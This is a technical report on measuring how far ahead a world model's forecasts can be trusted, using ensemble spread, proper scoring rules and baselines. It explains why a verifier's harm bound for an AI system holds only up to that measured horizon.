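# Estimating how far ahead a world model can be trusted: ensemble spread, held-out skill and limits on harm bounds

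## What a prediction horizon is and why a bound on harm needs one

A world model predicts future states of an environment, often from the actions taken in it. Its predictions usually get worse the further ahead they reach. Its *usable prediction horizon* is the longest lead time at which they still meet a stated standard for a stated quantity. Weather forecasting has the longest record of measuring such horizons, and ecologists took up the idea in the 2010s. The horizon now matters for a proposal in AI safety to let an AI system act only when software can show that the system's probability of causing harm stays below some limit.

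Suppose an AI system runs a regional electricity grid. A program called a verifier uses a world model of demand, weather and equipment to calculate that the system has less than a 1% chance of cutting off power to a hospital within the next 30 days. Engineers have compared the model's forecasts with later events and found them accurate up to 10 days ahead, but nobody has shown that they are accurate for the remaining 20 days.

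The chance of harm by day 30 is the chance of harm by day 10, plus the chance of getting through the first 10 days safely and then suffering harm in the next 20. The engineers' test is evidence only about the first part. The second part covers two thirds of the period, and the world model estimates it at lead times that nobody has checked. A true 30-day bound is also a 10-day bound, since any harm by day 10 is also harm by day 30, but a true 10-day bound may not hold for 30 days. The engineers could perhaps defend "under 1% within 10 days", but not yet the 30-day figure that the verifier printed.

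### What the guarantee is a guarantee about

The example's terms come from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper that groups several research agendas under one name. All of them combine a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model mathematically describes how the AI system affects the outside world, including uncertainty. The safety specification mathematically describes which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a quantitative guarantee, ideally a proof that others can audit, that the AI system satisfies the specification *with respect to the world model*.

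In the paper's appendix, a world model is a function that takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over states and observations. A specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a world model and a policy (the rule by which the AI system picks its actions). The verifier computes or estimates that number. The real grid and its hospital are not inputs to any of these functions, so even a proof that the probability of failure is zero is a statement about the model. The world-model function also covers only a single step, so a claim about 30 days requires feeding the model's outputs back into it repeatedly. Researchers call the resulting trajectory a rollout, and errors can build up along it.

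The harm bounds proposed in this line of work refer to specific times. In *Safeguarded AI*, the founding document of a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, Dalrymple (2024) gives an example of a specification: the probability that the AI controller harms someone who would have been unharmed had it done nothing must be below 1 in 10,000. He wants certificates that if condition A holds at time t₀, the probability of B at time t₁ lies within a certain range. Someone has to choose t₁, and the form of the certificate allows them to choose a time further ahead than the world model can reliably predict.

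Under Dalrymple and colleagues' definition, the world model must cover all potential future effects that bear on the specification, with no end date. They also describe a less demanding option, which is to deploy the system for a finite period and shut it down or move it to a safe mode if it has not passed verification again by the end. They expect shorter periods to make guarantees more reliable and proofs easier, but they give no rule for setting the length. A measured prediction horizon is the natural candidate for an upper limit on that length, though the model's errors could still invalidate a harm bound within that limit.

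Companies do not deploy frontier AI this way today. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that current methods cannot give strong assurance about how frontier systems will behave. In version 2.0 of *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann (2026) explains that international agreement on verifying AI systems before deployment has become less likely, and that the British programme now concentrates on tools for formal modelling and verification. Those tools should still let users write specifications that include upper bounds on the probability of a harmful outcome.

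### Forecasts, baselines and tests

*Lead time* is the time between issuing a forecast and the moment it is about. A forecast issued on Monday for Thursday has a lead time of three days. An *ensemble* is a set of forecasts for the same moment. For weather forecasting, the National Research Council's *Glossary* (1999) defines it as several runs of a model from slightly perturbed starting conditions. Forecasters average the runs to get a better single forecast, and also use them to judge how reliable that forecast is and to attach probabilities to the outcomes. The standard deviation of the runs is the *ensemble spread*.

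Two simple forecasts serve as baselines. *Persistence* forecasts that nothing changes. According to the American Meteorological Society's *Glossary of Meteorology*, forecasters often use it as a standard of comparison, especially for very short lead times. *Climatology* ignores the current state and forecasts the long-run distribution of outcomes for the place and season. *Skill of global raw and postprocessed ensemble predictions of rainfall* (2017), a study of northern tropical Africa, describes the simplest way to build a climatological forecast: take the observations for the same place and day of the year from each of the previous 30 years, and treat them as a 30-member ensemble.

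*Held-out data* are observations that the modellers withheld when fitting the model. In a *backtest*, modellers make forecasts from past dates using only what was known then, and score them against what happened. To compare the model with a baseline, forecasters use a *skill score*, which is one minus the ratio of the model's score to the baseline's. Zero means the model did no better than the baseline.

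### The potential, actual and relative horizons

"Good up to 10 days" could mean several things. *The ecological forecast limit revisited* (Wesselkamp, Albrecht and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes these meanings for ecology. It uses "forecast limit" for what this report calls the "horizon", and "forecast horizon" for the length of time over which someone runs a forecast. The distinction matters because anyone can run a model for as long as they like. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for world models in robotics, warns that "a configured query budget is not an empirical stability horizon". *Reduced-Order Models* (2026) contrasts older engineering models, whose certificates reached tens of seconds, with learned world models that run stably for much longer but have no certificate.

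Wesselkamp and colleagues compute every kind of horizon from a reference that stands in for the truth, a score that measures how far the forecast is from the reference, and a tolerance, which is the worst score they will accept. The horizon is the first lead time at which the score reaches the tolerance.

The **potential horizon** is computed entirely from a model, without observations. One simulated run is treated as the truth, an ensemble from the same model is the forecast, and the model's long-run distribution is the climatology that the ensemble has to beat. Wesselkamp and colleagues computed it for the Ricker equation, a simple model of population growth, with 1,000 simulated runs. In their first forecast, the ensemble stopped beating the climatology after 9 generations. The potential horizon can be computed where there are no data yet, but it assumes the model is perfect, and Wesselkamp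 and colleagues treat it as an upper limit conditional on the model.

The **actual horizon** (called "actual" in the paper's title but "absolute" in its text) compares forecasts with observations and ends when the error exceeds a fixed limit. Wesselkamp and colleagues applied it to a simulation of tree heights at 269 forest sites in Freiburg. They set the limit at the gap to the neighbouring yield class, the grade foresters give a stand for its productivity. On average, the forecasts for Douglas fir exceeded the limit from the start, so their horizon was zero years, while those for some spruce and beech stands stayed within it until the simulation ended. Because they had only three inventories per stand and reconstructed the "observed" heights from yield tables, they present this as a demonstration of the method and do not judge the forest model.

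The **relative horizon** is the lead time at which the model's skill score falls to zero, meaning that its predictions no longer match observations better than a baseline's do. When the baseline is climatology, this is called the *forecast skill horizon*, which researchers at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) measured for weather ensembles.

If the grid engineers computed a potential horizon, they learned only about their model, not about the grid. If they computed a relative horizon, they know that for 10 days the model beats climatology, the usual pattern for the season. That is useful evidence, but the hospital loses power when the load on some line passes a physical limit, and a forecast can beat climatology without being accurate enough to predict that. An actual horizon, with a tolerance derived from the physical limit, is closer to what the harm bound requires.

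A horizon also doesn't show how bad the forecasts are beyond it. A model whose forecasts revert to climatology after day 10 would in effect give the verifier the long-run rate of such power cuts, which is uninformative but not misleading. But models don't reliably revert to climatology. *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026) reports that existing physics-based weather ensembles routinely score much worse than climatology at long lead times.

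### Why a horizon belongs to a quantity, a scale and a standard

Strictly speaking, a model has no horizon of its own. The clearest illustration is the third case in Wesselkamp and colleagues, a neural network that imitates ECMWF's land-surface model. They started it repeatedly over about nine weeks at one French station and scored it against that station's climatology. The average horizons were:

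| Depth | Soil temperature | Soil moisture |
|---|---|---|
| Surface layer | 6 hours | 3 days |
| First layer below | not reached within two weeks | about 20 days |
| Second layer below | close to the limit at 11 days | about 4 days |

The network, station and score were the same throughout. Part of the difference may come from a mismatch of scale, since the network uses a 31-kilometre grid and local conditions can dominate the temperature of the top few centimetres.

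*The ecological forecast horizon, and examples of its uses and determinants* (Petchey, Pontarp and colleagues, 2015) introduced the concept to ecology. Its first step in defining a useful forecast is choosing the variable. In the paper's simulations of competing species, total biomass had a longer horizon than the abundance of a single species when the species evolved, but about the same horizon when they did not.

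In a forum discussion of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, one reply to a critic argues that the world model need only predict the variables that matter to the safety specification, within the range of outputs the AI system may produce. That makes the modeller's task smaller, but it also means that a long horizon for other variables does little to support a harm bound. If a model predicts total regional demand well for 10 days, that shows little about how far ahead it can be trusted for the line that feeds the hospital.

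The prediction horizon depends on scale because averaging removes some of the detail that is hardest to predict. The ECMWF study, as *Probabilistic Transformers* summarises it, found horizons of two to three weeks for conditions at a given instant, and approaching a month for averages over space and time. *Entropic learning enables skilful forecasts of ENSO phase* (2025) reports skill over climatology at 22 months for the phase of El Niño, a slow pattern across the tropical Pacific, and skill lasting 24 months by a different score.

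How much a looser error tolerance extends the horizon depends on the system. In the Freiburg forest, accepting an error of two yield classes instead of one would extend the horizon of three of the five species to the end of the simulation. In the chaotic case that Petchey and colleagues describe, a small initial error δ₀ grows exponentially at a rate λ, the Lyapunov exponent, and reaches a tolerance Δ after roughly (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀). With λ at 0.5 per day, doubling the tolerance adds only about 1.4 days, whether the horizon was 5 days or 15.

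Baselines can also mislead. *From Nowcasting to Forecasting* (2026) tests cloud-cover forecasts against a form of persistence that carries the observed clouds along with the flow. The model's relative skill rises with lead time over the 12-hour window because the baseline deteriorates. A horizon defined against that baseline lies somewhere beyond the window, even if the forecasts themselves are getting worse. A climatology baseline also has to be well built, because a weak one is easier to beat. The African rainfall study improved its climatology by adding the observations from two days either side of the date.

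The measured horizon can change even with how the test is set up. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) tests whether two learned predictors rank an expert's actions ahead of 100 random alternatives when the goal is a given number of steps away. For both predictors, the measured limit was 10 steps with 5-step rollouts and at least 20 steps, the longest distance tested, with 20-step rollouts.

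*Forecast error growth* (Chu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the horizon of an average forecast from the average horizon of individual forecasts. In the Ricker experiment, repeated from many starting times, the first was 22 generations and the second was 16, with a standard deviation of 12. That spread matters to an operator who will deploy a system once, from today's conditions, because the horizon of that one forecast could be far from the average.

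A model's skill can also disappear at some lead times and return at later ones. Petchey and colleagues call these gaps "blind-spots", and definitions of the horizon treat them differently. *Rolling-Origin Validation Reverses Model Rankings in Multi-Step PM10 Forecasting* (2026), a study of particulate air pollution, tests seven lead times and sets the horizon at the last one where the model beats persistence, whereas Wesselkamp and colleagues end the horizon at the first lead time where the model fails. If a model beat its baseline at every lead time except the fifth, the first rule would give a horizon of seven and the second would end it at the fifth. A bound on harm has to hold through the whole period, so it needs the second rule.

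## Theory: what ensemble spread says about forecast error

The potential horizon rests on the assumption that disagreement among an ensemble's members shows how wrong their average will be. This is provably true if the truth behaves statistically like one more member. The usual check on that condition compares average spread with average error, but an ensemble can pass the check while badly violating the condition.

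### The spread-error identity

Suppose that on a given day the truth y and the N ensemble members are independent draws from one distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The ensemble mean x̄ misses μ by an amount with variance σ²/N, because averaging N independent draws divides the variance by N. The truth misses μ by an amount with variance σ². The two misses are independent, so their variances add:

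E[(y − x̄)²] = σ² + σ²/N = σ²(1 + 1/N)

Over many days the draws are not independent, because a cold spell makes the truth and all the members cold together, but the identity still holds. Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?*, start from *exchangeability*, a weaker condition under which shuffling the labels "truth", "member 1", "member 2" and so on leaves the joint distribution unchanged. Let v be the variance of each quantity over all days and c the covariance between any two of them. The expected squared error of the ensemble mean is then v + [v + (N − 1)c]/N − 2c, which simplifies to (v − c)(1 + 1/N). Here v − c is the expected variance of the members within a single forecast.

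To test this, forecasters divide the spread by the root-mean-square error of the ensemble mean. Small ensembles need a correction, which Roberts and Leutbecher (2025) give in *Unbiased evaluation and calibration of ensemble forecast anomalies*. If the spread uses the divisor N, the members' variance around their own mean averages only σ²(N − 1)/N, because the mean is computed from those same members. Dividing by the expected squared error gives (N − 1)/(N + 1). A perfect ensemble therefore has a raw ratio of √((N − 1)/(N + 1)), which multiplying by √((N + 1)/(N − 1)) corrects to 1. The raw ratio is about 0.82 for a perfect 5-member ensemble and 0.98 for a perfect 50-member one, so without the correction the small ensemble would look overconfident. If the spread uses the divisor N − 1, the correction factor is smaller, √((N + 1)/N).

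Other details of the calculation can change the ratio just as much. *Huge Ensembles Part I* (2024), which evaluates a learned weather model from 732 starting times, averages the variances over the globe and starting times before taking the square root. Averaging standard deviations instead would understate the spread. For example, with variances of 1 and 9, the square root of the mean variance is 2.24, but the mean standard deviation is 2. When the reference is an observation with its own measurement error, the variance of that error must first be subtracted from the squared error.

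Long-range forecasters also work with departures from a long-run mean, which they may have to estimate from a few years. Including the year under test in that mean makes the error look too small, while leaving it out makes the error look too large. Roberts and Leutbecher found that with five years of past forecasts, this choice alone can change the spread-error ratio by 12% in either direction.

### Saturation and the spread-only horizon

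As lead time grows, the starting state matters less, and eventually forecast and truth are independent draws from climatology. The squared difference between two such draws averages twice their variance, so a single forecast's expected squared error levels off at twice the climatological variance. *Forecast error growth* derives this from a more general result. If forecast and truth follow the same equations from equally uncertain starting states, the expected squared error at every lead time is twice the variance of the forecast distribution. The mean of a large ensemble instead approaches the climatological mean, so its expected squared error levels off at about the climatological variance.

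The error of a persistence forecast levels off at √2 times climatology's root-mean-square error, and *Prediction Beyond the Medium Range with an Atmosphere-Ocean Model* (2024) notes that the error of a model with a realistic climatology should level off at the same height. If a single forecast's error stays well below this plateau at long lead times, it is more likely that the model varies too little than that it is skilful.

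The factor of two can also mislead people who measure spread by differencing pairs of members. *Spread/Error relationship and spatial error structure of precipitation ensemble nowcasting* (2026) points out that the variance of these differences is twice the ensemble variance at any lead time. In its rainfall forecasts, the ensemble mean at saturation often had about a tenth of the observations' power (a measure of variability at each spatial scale). The mean was nearly featureless, although the individual members still looked like rain.

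The spread-only horizon follows from the identity. Let S²(τ) be the average ensemble variance at lead time τ, and σₓ² the variance of the model's own climatology. In a perfect ensemble the ensemble mean has an expected squared error of (1 + 1/N)S²(τ), while a forecast of the climatological mean has σₓ². The skill score is

1 − (1 + 1/N) S²(τ)/σₓ²

and the horizon is the lead time at which it falls to zero, or to whatever small value the forecaster chooses.

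Dirkson and Buehner write the same ensemble variance as S² = σₓ²(1 − r), where r is the correlation between two members over many forecasts. Substituting this into the skill score shows that the ensemble mean beats climatology when r is above 1/(N + 1). This threshold is 0.5 for a single forecast, about 0.17 for five members and about 0.02 for fifty, so a user can lengthen the same model's horizon by running it more times.

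With a large ensemble, the spread approaches its ceiling gradually, so the estimated horizon depends strongly on the threshold. If r halves every three days, the ensemble variance reaches 90% of the climatological variance after 10 days, 95% after 13 and 99% after 20. The choice of climatology also matters. If a model's long-run variance is only 80% of the observed variance and its user sets the threshold at 95% of the *observed* variance, the spread never reaches the threshold. The calculation then returns an infinite horizon only because the model varies too little.

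### Where the spread comes from

An ensemble measures only the uncertainty that its builders chose to vary.

The oldest way to build an ensemble is to run one model from slightly different starting states. *Forecast error growth* reviews a simple equation for how the error grows, dv/dt = αv + s, where v is the squared error, α is the rate at which small errors grow and s is the contribution of systematic model error. Two runs of the same model have the same systematic error, so s does not push them apart. The paper's sample plot uses a starting v of 30, α = 0.6 and s = 80. With time in days, the squared error after three days is about 855, while the squared distance between two runs that started equally far apart is about 181. The ensemble would therefore show roughly a fifth of the real squared error. A learned model that damps small disturbances would underestimate the error even more,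 because its runs would separate too slowly even without s.

**Model parameters.** Modellers can instead vary the model by changing its parameters or by training several networks from different random initial weights. The resulting spread reflects *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the right model. Grimit and Mass's *Forecasting mesoscale uncertainty* describes two eight-member weather ensembles at the University of Washington. One ran a single model from the starting analyses of several weather centres, and the other used the same starting data but also perturbed the model. Members had different biases, which distorted the spread, so the forecasters corrected each member using its errors over the previous 14 days.

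The networks in an ensemble tend to disagree where the training data don't determine the answer. Their spread doesn't include errors that the data or the design causes in all of them. It also excludes randomness in the world if each network outputs only a best guess, and uncertainty about the current state unless the inputs are varied too.

**Injected randomness.** A third method adds random numbers during the run. ECMWF, for example, randomly perturbs the part of its model that approximates processes too small to simulate directly, to represent model error. The quality of the resulting spread depends on the noise the designers choose. They often tune the noise until spread matches error, and Dirkson and Buehner report that operational centres often rely on that match alone. After such tuning, a good spread-error ratio on the same data is not independent evidence that the ensemble is sound.

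None of these methods detects an error that all members share. *Understanding the superiority of multi-model ensemble forecasts through reservoir computing* (2026) states that the error of the mean shrinks like 1/√N if the models' errors are independent and average zero. If every member instead has the same bias b, the expected squared error becomes σ²(1 + 1/N) + b², and adding members does not reduce the b² term. The spread stays at σ. In a large ensemble, a bias half the size of the spread lowers the spread-error ratio only to 0.89, and a bias as large as the spread lowers it to 0.71. For example, if an electricity grid operator trains twenty demand models on the same ten mild winters, their forecasts for a severe cold spell may agree closely and all be wrong.

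Spread can also overstate forecast error. In the reservoir-computing experiments, a few models had exceptionally large errors, and an ensemble's accuracy depended heavily on whether it included one. One such member can also inflate the spread.

### Why spread predicts individual errors poorly

The identity concerns averages over many forecasts. For an operator about to act on a single forecast, a small spread is only weak evidence of a small error, even if the ensemble is perfect. Whitaker and Loughe (1998), in *The relationship between ensemble spread and ensemble mean skill*, explain that the correlation between spread and error need not be high, and that it should be larger where spread varies more from day to day.

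The reason is that spread sets the width of the distribution from which the error comes, and each forecast gets one draw from it. If errors are normal and σ is the true spread, the absolute error is σ|z|, with z a standard normal draw. Even on a day with a large σ, z can land near zero. Suppose also that the logarithm of σ varies from case to case with standard deviation β. For a large ensemble, the squared correlation between spread and absolute error is then

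ρ² = (2/π)(1 − e^(−β²)) / (1 − (2/π)e^(−β²))

If spread never changes, β is zero and so is the correlation. As β grows without limit, the correlation approaches √(2/π), about 0.80, the ceiling Grimit and Mass cite. They say β is typically between 0.3 and 0.5 for real weather ensembles. For those values, the formula gives correlations of only 0.36 to 0.53, even if the ensemble has no flaws.

Grimit and Mass also simulated 10,000 forecasts from a perfect 50-member ensemble with β at 0.5 to measure how much the ensemble helps predict the distribution of the error. Using the ensemble improved a standard score for probability forecasts by 6% compared with using the whole record of past errors every time. Most of the improvement came on days when the spread was unusually large or small.

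A raw correlation between spread and error is therefore a poor test. *Assessing the ensemble spread-error relationship* (2014) recommends comparing it with its theoretical limit. The study did this for temperatures in the western United States and for the flow of the Brahmaputra. It found that statistical post-processing could raise the spread-skill relation to that of a perfect ensemble, but that this removed some of the information the changing spread might have carried.

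### Binning by spread, and why small ensembles flatten the slope

A better test is to sort past forecasts into bins by ensemble variance and average the squared error within each bin, which smooths out chance variation between individual cases. In a reliable ensemble with very many members, each bin's average squared error (after the correction for ensemble size) equals its average variance, so plotting error against variance puts the bins on a line with slope 1.

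Rupp, Spaeth and Birner (2025), in *A spread-versus-error framework to reliably quantify the potential for subseasonal windows*, applied this to ECMWF forecasts 14 to 46 days ahead. At a point in northern Europe, 50-member ensembles gave a slope of 0.62 for the height of a low-level pressure surface. To find out what such a number could mean, they built a toy model in which they controlled the true spread and the model's version of it. The reference case had 100 members, 3,000 forecasts and a perfect model, and each other case changed one thing:

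| Change from the reference case | Slope |
|---|---|
| None | 0.99 |
| 10 members | 0.36 |
| True spread varies 75% less | 0.60 |
| True spread varies 75% more | 1.00 |
| Model understates the variation in spread by 75% | 1.78 |
| Model overstates the variation in spread by 75% | 0.58 |
| Only 60 forecasts (two random runs) | −0.15 and 1.46 |

A slope of about 0.6 can thus come from a faulty model, or from a perfect model in a place where uncertainty hardly varies. In parts of eastern Canada, the real forecasts had slopes near zero even with 100 ensemble members. Rupp and colleagues attribute much of this to how little the true spread varies there.

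Spaeth and Roberts (2026), in *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates*, worked out the mathematics of the flattening. The variance s² computed from a finite ensemble is the true variance σ² plus sampling noise. The cases with the largest s² include some whose true variance was ordinary and whose members happened to scatter widely. Their errors are ordinary too, so they pull the top bin below the line, and the reverse happens in the bottom bin. For a perfectly reliable ensemble, the expected slope is

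Var(σ²) / (Var(σ²) + Var(noise)) = 1 − Var(noise)/Var(s²)

where the variances of σ² and s² are taken across cases. For normally distributed members, the noise in s² has a standard deviation of √(2/(N − 1)) times σ². That is 47% of the true variance with 10 members and still 14% with 100. Applied to the toy model of Rupp and colleagues, the formula gives slopes of about 0.39 and 0.88. The second figure suggests that their 0.99 owed something to chance or to the binning, and that even 100 members should not be held to a slope of exactly 1.

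With at least four ensemble members, forecasters can estimate the noise from the members' scatter and calculate the expected slope without observations. Spaeth and Roberts tested this on ECMWF temperature forecasts for the fourth week ahead, using nine-member ensembles. They first treated one member as the truth, which makes the model perfect by construction, and the map of slopes matched the formula's almost exactly (a pattern correlation above 0.99). When they used a reconstruction of the real weather as the truth, the slope differed significantly from the expected one over only about 15% of the globe, compared with about 5% expected by chance.

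So most of the flattening in those forecasts was not evidence against the model. But small ensembles make real faults harder to detect, and a slope that matches its expected value does not rule out other errors. The flattening also matters in practice to anyone using today's spread from ten members, because the expected error differs less from its usual size than the spread suggests. Rupp and colleagues propose correcting for this by rescaling the variance, or by averaging the spread over time, which has much the same effect as adding members.

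### Equal spread and error do not establish reliability

Dirkson and Buehner's criticism applies to the spread-error ratio itself, however large the ensemble. They drop the assumption that the truth behaves like a member and work out the expected gap between the ensemble variance (corrected for ensemble size) and the squared error:

E[gap] = −(Δμ)² + Δσ² − 2ΔΣ

Δμ is the difference between the long-run means of the model and the truth, and Δσ² is the difference between their long-run variances. ΔΣ is the covariance between two members minus the covariance between a member and the truth. Reliability, as far as means and variances can show it, requires all three to be zero, but a spread-error ratio of 1 requires only that the terms cancel.

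In one of their simulations, the truth has a variance of 1 and each member has a variance of 4. The covariance is 3.3 between two members and 1.8 between a member and the truth. The ensemble variance is 4 − 3.3 = 0.7, and the squared error of a large ensemble's mean is 1 + 3.3 − 2 × 1.8 = 0.7, so their ratio is exactly 1, the ideal value. Another common check is the rank histogram, which counts how often the truth falls into each gap between the sorted members. It was flat, the result a reliable ensemble should give. Yet when the ensemble forecast something far from normal, the truth tended to lie among the least extreme members, and the ensemble heavily over-forecast extreme events.

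In that example, the skill score computed from spread alone is 1 − 0.7/4, or about 0.83, but against the truth's own climatology it is 1 − 0.7/1, or 0.30. A forecaster who confirmed that spread equals error and then computed a potential horizon would still greatly overestimate the model's skill.

The pattern also occurs in practice. Dirkson and Buehner examined five-day temperature forecasts from Canada's 20-member operational ensemble over one summer. In a large part of the southeastern United States, the model's climatological variance was usually well above the real one, but the terms offset each other, so the ensemble passed a version of the spread-error test that removes mean bias. Even after they removed the average bias, the ensemble predicted temperatures in the top 5% too often.

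The test can also lead to the wrong repair. For example, if the truth has a variance of 1, and the members have twice its standard deviation and a correlation of 0.9 both with each other and with the truth, the ensemble variance is 0.4 and the squared error is 1.0. The ensemble looks overconfident, and the standard remedy is to add random noise with a variance of 0.6. Spread and error are then both 1.0, but the climatological mean has the same error, so the ensemble mean has no skill. The right repair is to halve every member's departure from the long-run mean, which lowers both spread and error to 0.1 and gives a skill score of 0.9.

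Dirkson and Buehner propose replacing the ratio with three numbers at each location and lead time: the bias in the mean, the bias in the climatological variance, and r − R, where R is the correlation between a member and the truth. A potential horizon uses r and assumes that R equals r, which can be checked only with observations.

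## Theory: scoring forecasts against a baseline and checking calibration at each lead time

Forecasters score each forecast with a penalty that depends on what happened. They average the penalties at each lead time and compare the result with a baseline's. They also check calibration, or whether the forecast probabilities match observed frequencies. Calibration alone cannot set a horizon, because a forecast can be perfectly calibrated and contain no information about the current state.

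### Proper and improper scores

Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 10% chance of a power cut tomorrow. Her employer scores her by the absolute difference between the probability she reports and the outcome, which is 1 for a power cut and 0 for none. If she reports 10%, her expected penalty is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. If she reports 0%, it is 0.10, so she can expect a better score by denying a risk she believes exists.

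A score is *proper* if a forecaster's expected penalty is lowest when she reports the distribution she believes, and *strictly proper* if every other report does worse. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) reviews three widely used examples.

The **Brier score** applies to events that either happen or don't. For a forecast probability p and an outcome y of 0 or 1, it is

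(p − y)²

In the example, the honest report has an expected penalty of 0.09, and a report of 0% has 0.10.

The **logarithmic score** is −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability, or probability density, that the forecast gave to the outcome y. With natural logarithms, the honest report has an expected penalty of about 0.33. Reporting 0% has an infinite expected penalty, because the penalty would be infinite if a power cut happened.

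The **continuous ranked probability score** (CRPS) applies to quantities such as temperature or demand. If F(x) is the forecast probability that the quantity will be at most x, then

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

where 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if the outcome y is at most x and 0 otherwise. This is the Brier score for "at most x", added up over every threshold x. It has the same units as the quantity, and for a forecast that consists of a single number it equals the absolute error. An equivalent form is

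CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. The CRPS gives credit for probability placed near the outcome, whereas the logarithmic score considers only the density at the outcome itself.

All proper scores rank the true distribution above any other forecast, but Waghmare and Ziegel point out that they can rank imperfect forecasts differently, even with unlimited data. For example, if an event has a 1% chance, a forecast of 0.01% gets a better expected Brier score than a forecast of 5%, but a worse expected logarithmic score. The choice of score matters for a bound on harm because understating the risk is the worse mistake. Average scores also reveal little about the tails of a distribution.

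A scoring rule can also be improper without its users noticing. Waghmare and Ziegel report that researchers in survival analysis devised versions of the CRPS and the Brier score that others later found to be improper. Survival analysis estimates the time until an event when some records end before the event happens, and data on rare harms would usually take the same form.

### Small ensembles and the fair CRPS

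For an ensemble with M members x₁ to x_M, the standard CRPS is

(1/M) Σ |xᵢ − y| − (1/(2M²)) Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ|

The double sum includes each member's distance from itself, which is zero, so dividing by M² understates the typical distance between members. The *fair CRPS* divides by the number of genuine pairs instead:

(1/M) Σ |xᵢ − y| − (1/(2M(M − 1))) Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ|

For a perfect ensemble of M members, the standard version of the score is on average 1 + 1/M times the score of an infinitely large ensemble, the same factor as in the spread-error identity. This makes the score 20% higher with five members and 2% higher with fifty. The fair version removes this increase.

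Without a correction, a score can also reward the wrong spread. *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods that minimize an (un)fair score* (2026) notes that the standard CRPS rewards overconfident ensembles. The uncorrected logarithmic score instead favours ensembles that are too wide, according to *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score* (2014).

If every ensemble member but one equals the outcome, the last member can take any value without changing the fair CRPS. *AIFS-CRPS* (2024) therefore trains a learned weather model on an "almost fair" mixture of the fair and standard versions. The fair CRPS also assumes that the members are independent draws from one distribution. *WeatherNext 3* (2026) reports the standard version partly for this reason, since its ensemble combines several separately trained networks, and partly because the standard version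 measures the forecasts users would receive. The fair CRPS estimates how good the model would be with unlimited members, so a verifier that can run only ten rollouts should use the standard score.

### A worked example in which skill never reaches zero

Let x be a quantity's departure from its seasonal normal, and suppose it follows a first-order autoregressive process:

xₜ₊₁ = 0.9 xₜ + noise

The noise is normal with variance 0.19, which makes the long-run variance of x equal to 1. Given today's value x₀, the best possible forecast h steps ahead is a normal distribution with mean 0.9ʰx₀ and variance σ² = 1 − 0.81ʰ. As h grows, the mean approaches zero and the variance approaches 1, so the forecast approaches climatology.

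If a forecast distribution is correct, the outcome is just another draw from it. Both expectations in the second form of the CRPS are then equal, and the expected score is ½E|X − X′|. For a normal distribution, X − X′ has standard deviation σ√2 and a mean absolute value of 2σ/√π, so the expected CRPS is σ/√π. Climatology has σ = 1 and scores 1/√π, or about 0.56. The forecast's skill score against climatology is therefore

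1 − √(1 − 0.81ʰ)

which is 0.56 at step 1, 0.19 at step 5, 0.06 at step 10 and 0.007 at step 20. It never reaches zero. Real forecasts can behave in a similar way. In *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables*, the learned model's CRPS skill declines smoothly towards zero over 40 days.

A horizon therefore always depends on a tolerance or on a statistical test of the score difference. In the example, the horizon is 11 steps if the forecaster requires a skill of at least 0.05, 18 steps if she requires 0.01, and 29 steps if she requires 0.001. If she uses a test instead, the horizon grows with the number of past forecasts, because the test can detect a smaller skill with more data. Wesselkamp and colleagues call zero skill a "natural yet liberal" threshold. They also describe tolerances based on how the forecast will be used. For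 example, in simulations that couple land and atmosphere, soil-temperature errors above 3 kelvin make the interaction unstable.

The forecast horizon also depends on the score. In the example, skill measured by the squared error of the forecast mean is 0.81ʰ, so the same requirement of 0.05 gives 14 steps instead of 11.

A small ensemble can make expected skill fall below zero when the process itself would not. With the standard CRPS, expected skill against a well-sampled climatology turns negative at step 9 for ten members and at step 16 for fifty. The fair CRPS gives positive expected skill at both steps.

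Forecasters also have to average the forecast's scores and the baseline's scores before dividing one by the other. *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules* (2019) warns that skill scores are in general improper, even when the underlying score is proper. Suppose power cuts happen on 10% of days and a forecaster knows nothing else. Her honest forecast is 10% every day, which matches climatology and so has zero skill. If she reports 0% instead, her Brier skill score is 1 on each day without a power cut and −0.23 on each day with one. These daily skill scores average 0.88. If she averages the Brier scores first and then divides, the skill of the same forecast is −0.11.

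### Choosing the baseline

The autoregressive forecast is the best possible one at every step, yet its horizon can be zero, finite or infinite depending on the baseline. The table gives its skill against four baselines, each of which issues a full distribution:

| Steps ahead | Climatology | Persistence | Damped persistence | Stale climatology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.61 |
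| 5 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 20 | 0.007 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.12 |

**Persistence** here is a normal distribution centred on today's value, with a spread that matches its past errors. As with the cloud-cover forecasts, skill against it rises with lead time, here towards 0.29, because persistence assumes that today's departure from the mean doesn't shrink. If persistence forecasts only a single number, skill is higher and rises towards 0.5. Because skill rises with lead time in both cases, neither comparison gives a horizon.

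**Damped persistence** mixes persistence and climatology. It multiplies today's departure from normal by the correlation between values h steps apart, and widens the spread as that correlation falls. For this process, it is the best possible forecast. A model of a real system that beats it must have learned more than how quickly departures from normal fade. But zero skill against damped persistence doesn't make a forecast untrustworthy, since the forecast may already be as good as the system allows. Climatology is the better baseline for deciding how far ahead a forecast still contains information about the current state.

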